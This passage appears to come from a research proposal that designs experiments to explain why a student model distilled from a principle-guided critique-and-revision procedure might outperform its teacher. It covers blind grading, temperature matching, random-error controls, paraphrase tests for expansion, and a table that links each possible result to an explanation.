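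1. **Grade the revisions.** Run the full procedure on the held-out prompts and have people mark each revision as acceptable, harmful or needlessly unhelpful, without knowing which system wrote it. Grade the training revisions in the same way.
2. **Compare the student with its teacher.** Have the same people grade the student's answers to the held-out prompts. Sample both systems at temperature 1, then compare them again at a temperature near 0. Include the original model, both with and without the principles in its prompt.
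3. **Replace the real errors with random ones.** Correct every unacceptable training revision. Then put equally many unacceptable revisions, of the same kinds, on prompts chosen at random. Train a second student on these data and a third on the fully corrected set.
4. **Estimate expansion.** Write 20 paraphrases of each held-out prompt that the procedure got wrong, check that they keep the user's purpose, and run the procedure on them. Record how often the revisions are acceptable, and whether the student corrects the original error.

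The student and the revisions need to be sampled at the same temperature, because a student at a low temperature could beat revisions sampled at temperature 1 just by avoiding rare slips. With 2,000 held-out prompts and scores near 80%, the difference between two systems would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, or less if their scores on the same prompts are positively correlated. A gain of 4 points would therefore be distinguishable from noise, but a gain of 1 point would not.

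| Result | Account it would support |
|---|---|
| The student beats the original model and matches the full procedure, but doesn't beat it | Amortisation of the principles and extra steps |
| The student beats the procedure at temperature 1, but not near 0 | Removal of errors that vary between samples |
| The student with random errors does much better than the one with real errors | The real errors are systematic, and the student learns them |
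| These two students do equally well, and both beat their training revisions | The real errors behave like random ones |
| The student mostly corrects errors whose paraphrases had acceptable revisions | Expansion |
| The student beats the procedure early in training, then loses its lead | Early learning, followed by copying of the errors |

Expansion would need one further check, because prompts whose paraphrases get good revisions may just be easier. Another attempt at the same prompt might then have succeeded too. The researchers could rerun the procedure 20 times on each original prompt and compare prompts with equal success rates. If the student still corrected more errors where the paraphrases had received good revisions, those revisions would probably have caused the extra corrections.

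Two extra students would help explain the source of any gain. One would learn from revisions written without a critique. If it did as well as the main student, the principles would matter more than the critiques. The other would start from a different pretrained model of similar ability. If it copied fewer of the teacher's errors, that would support accounts based on differences between student and teacher. The comparison would be clean only if this student and the main student did equally well on the fully corrected data.
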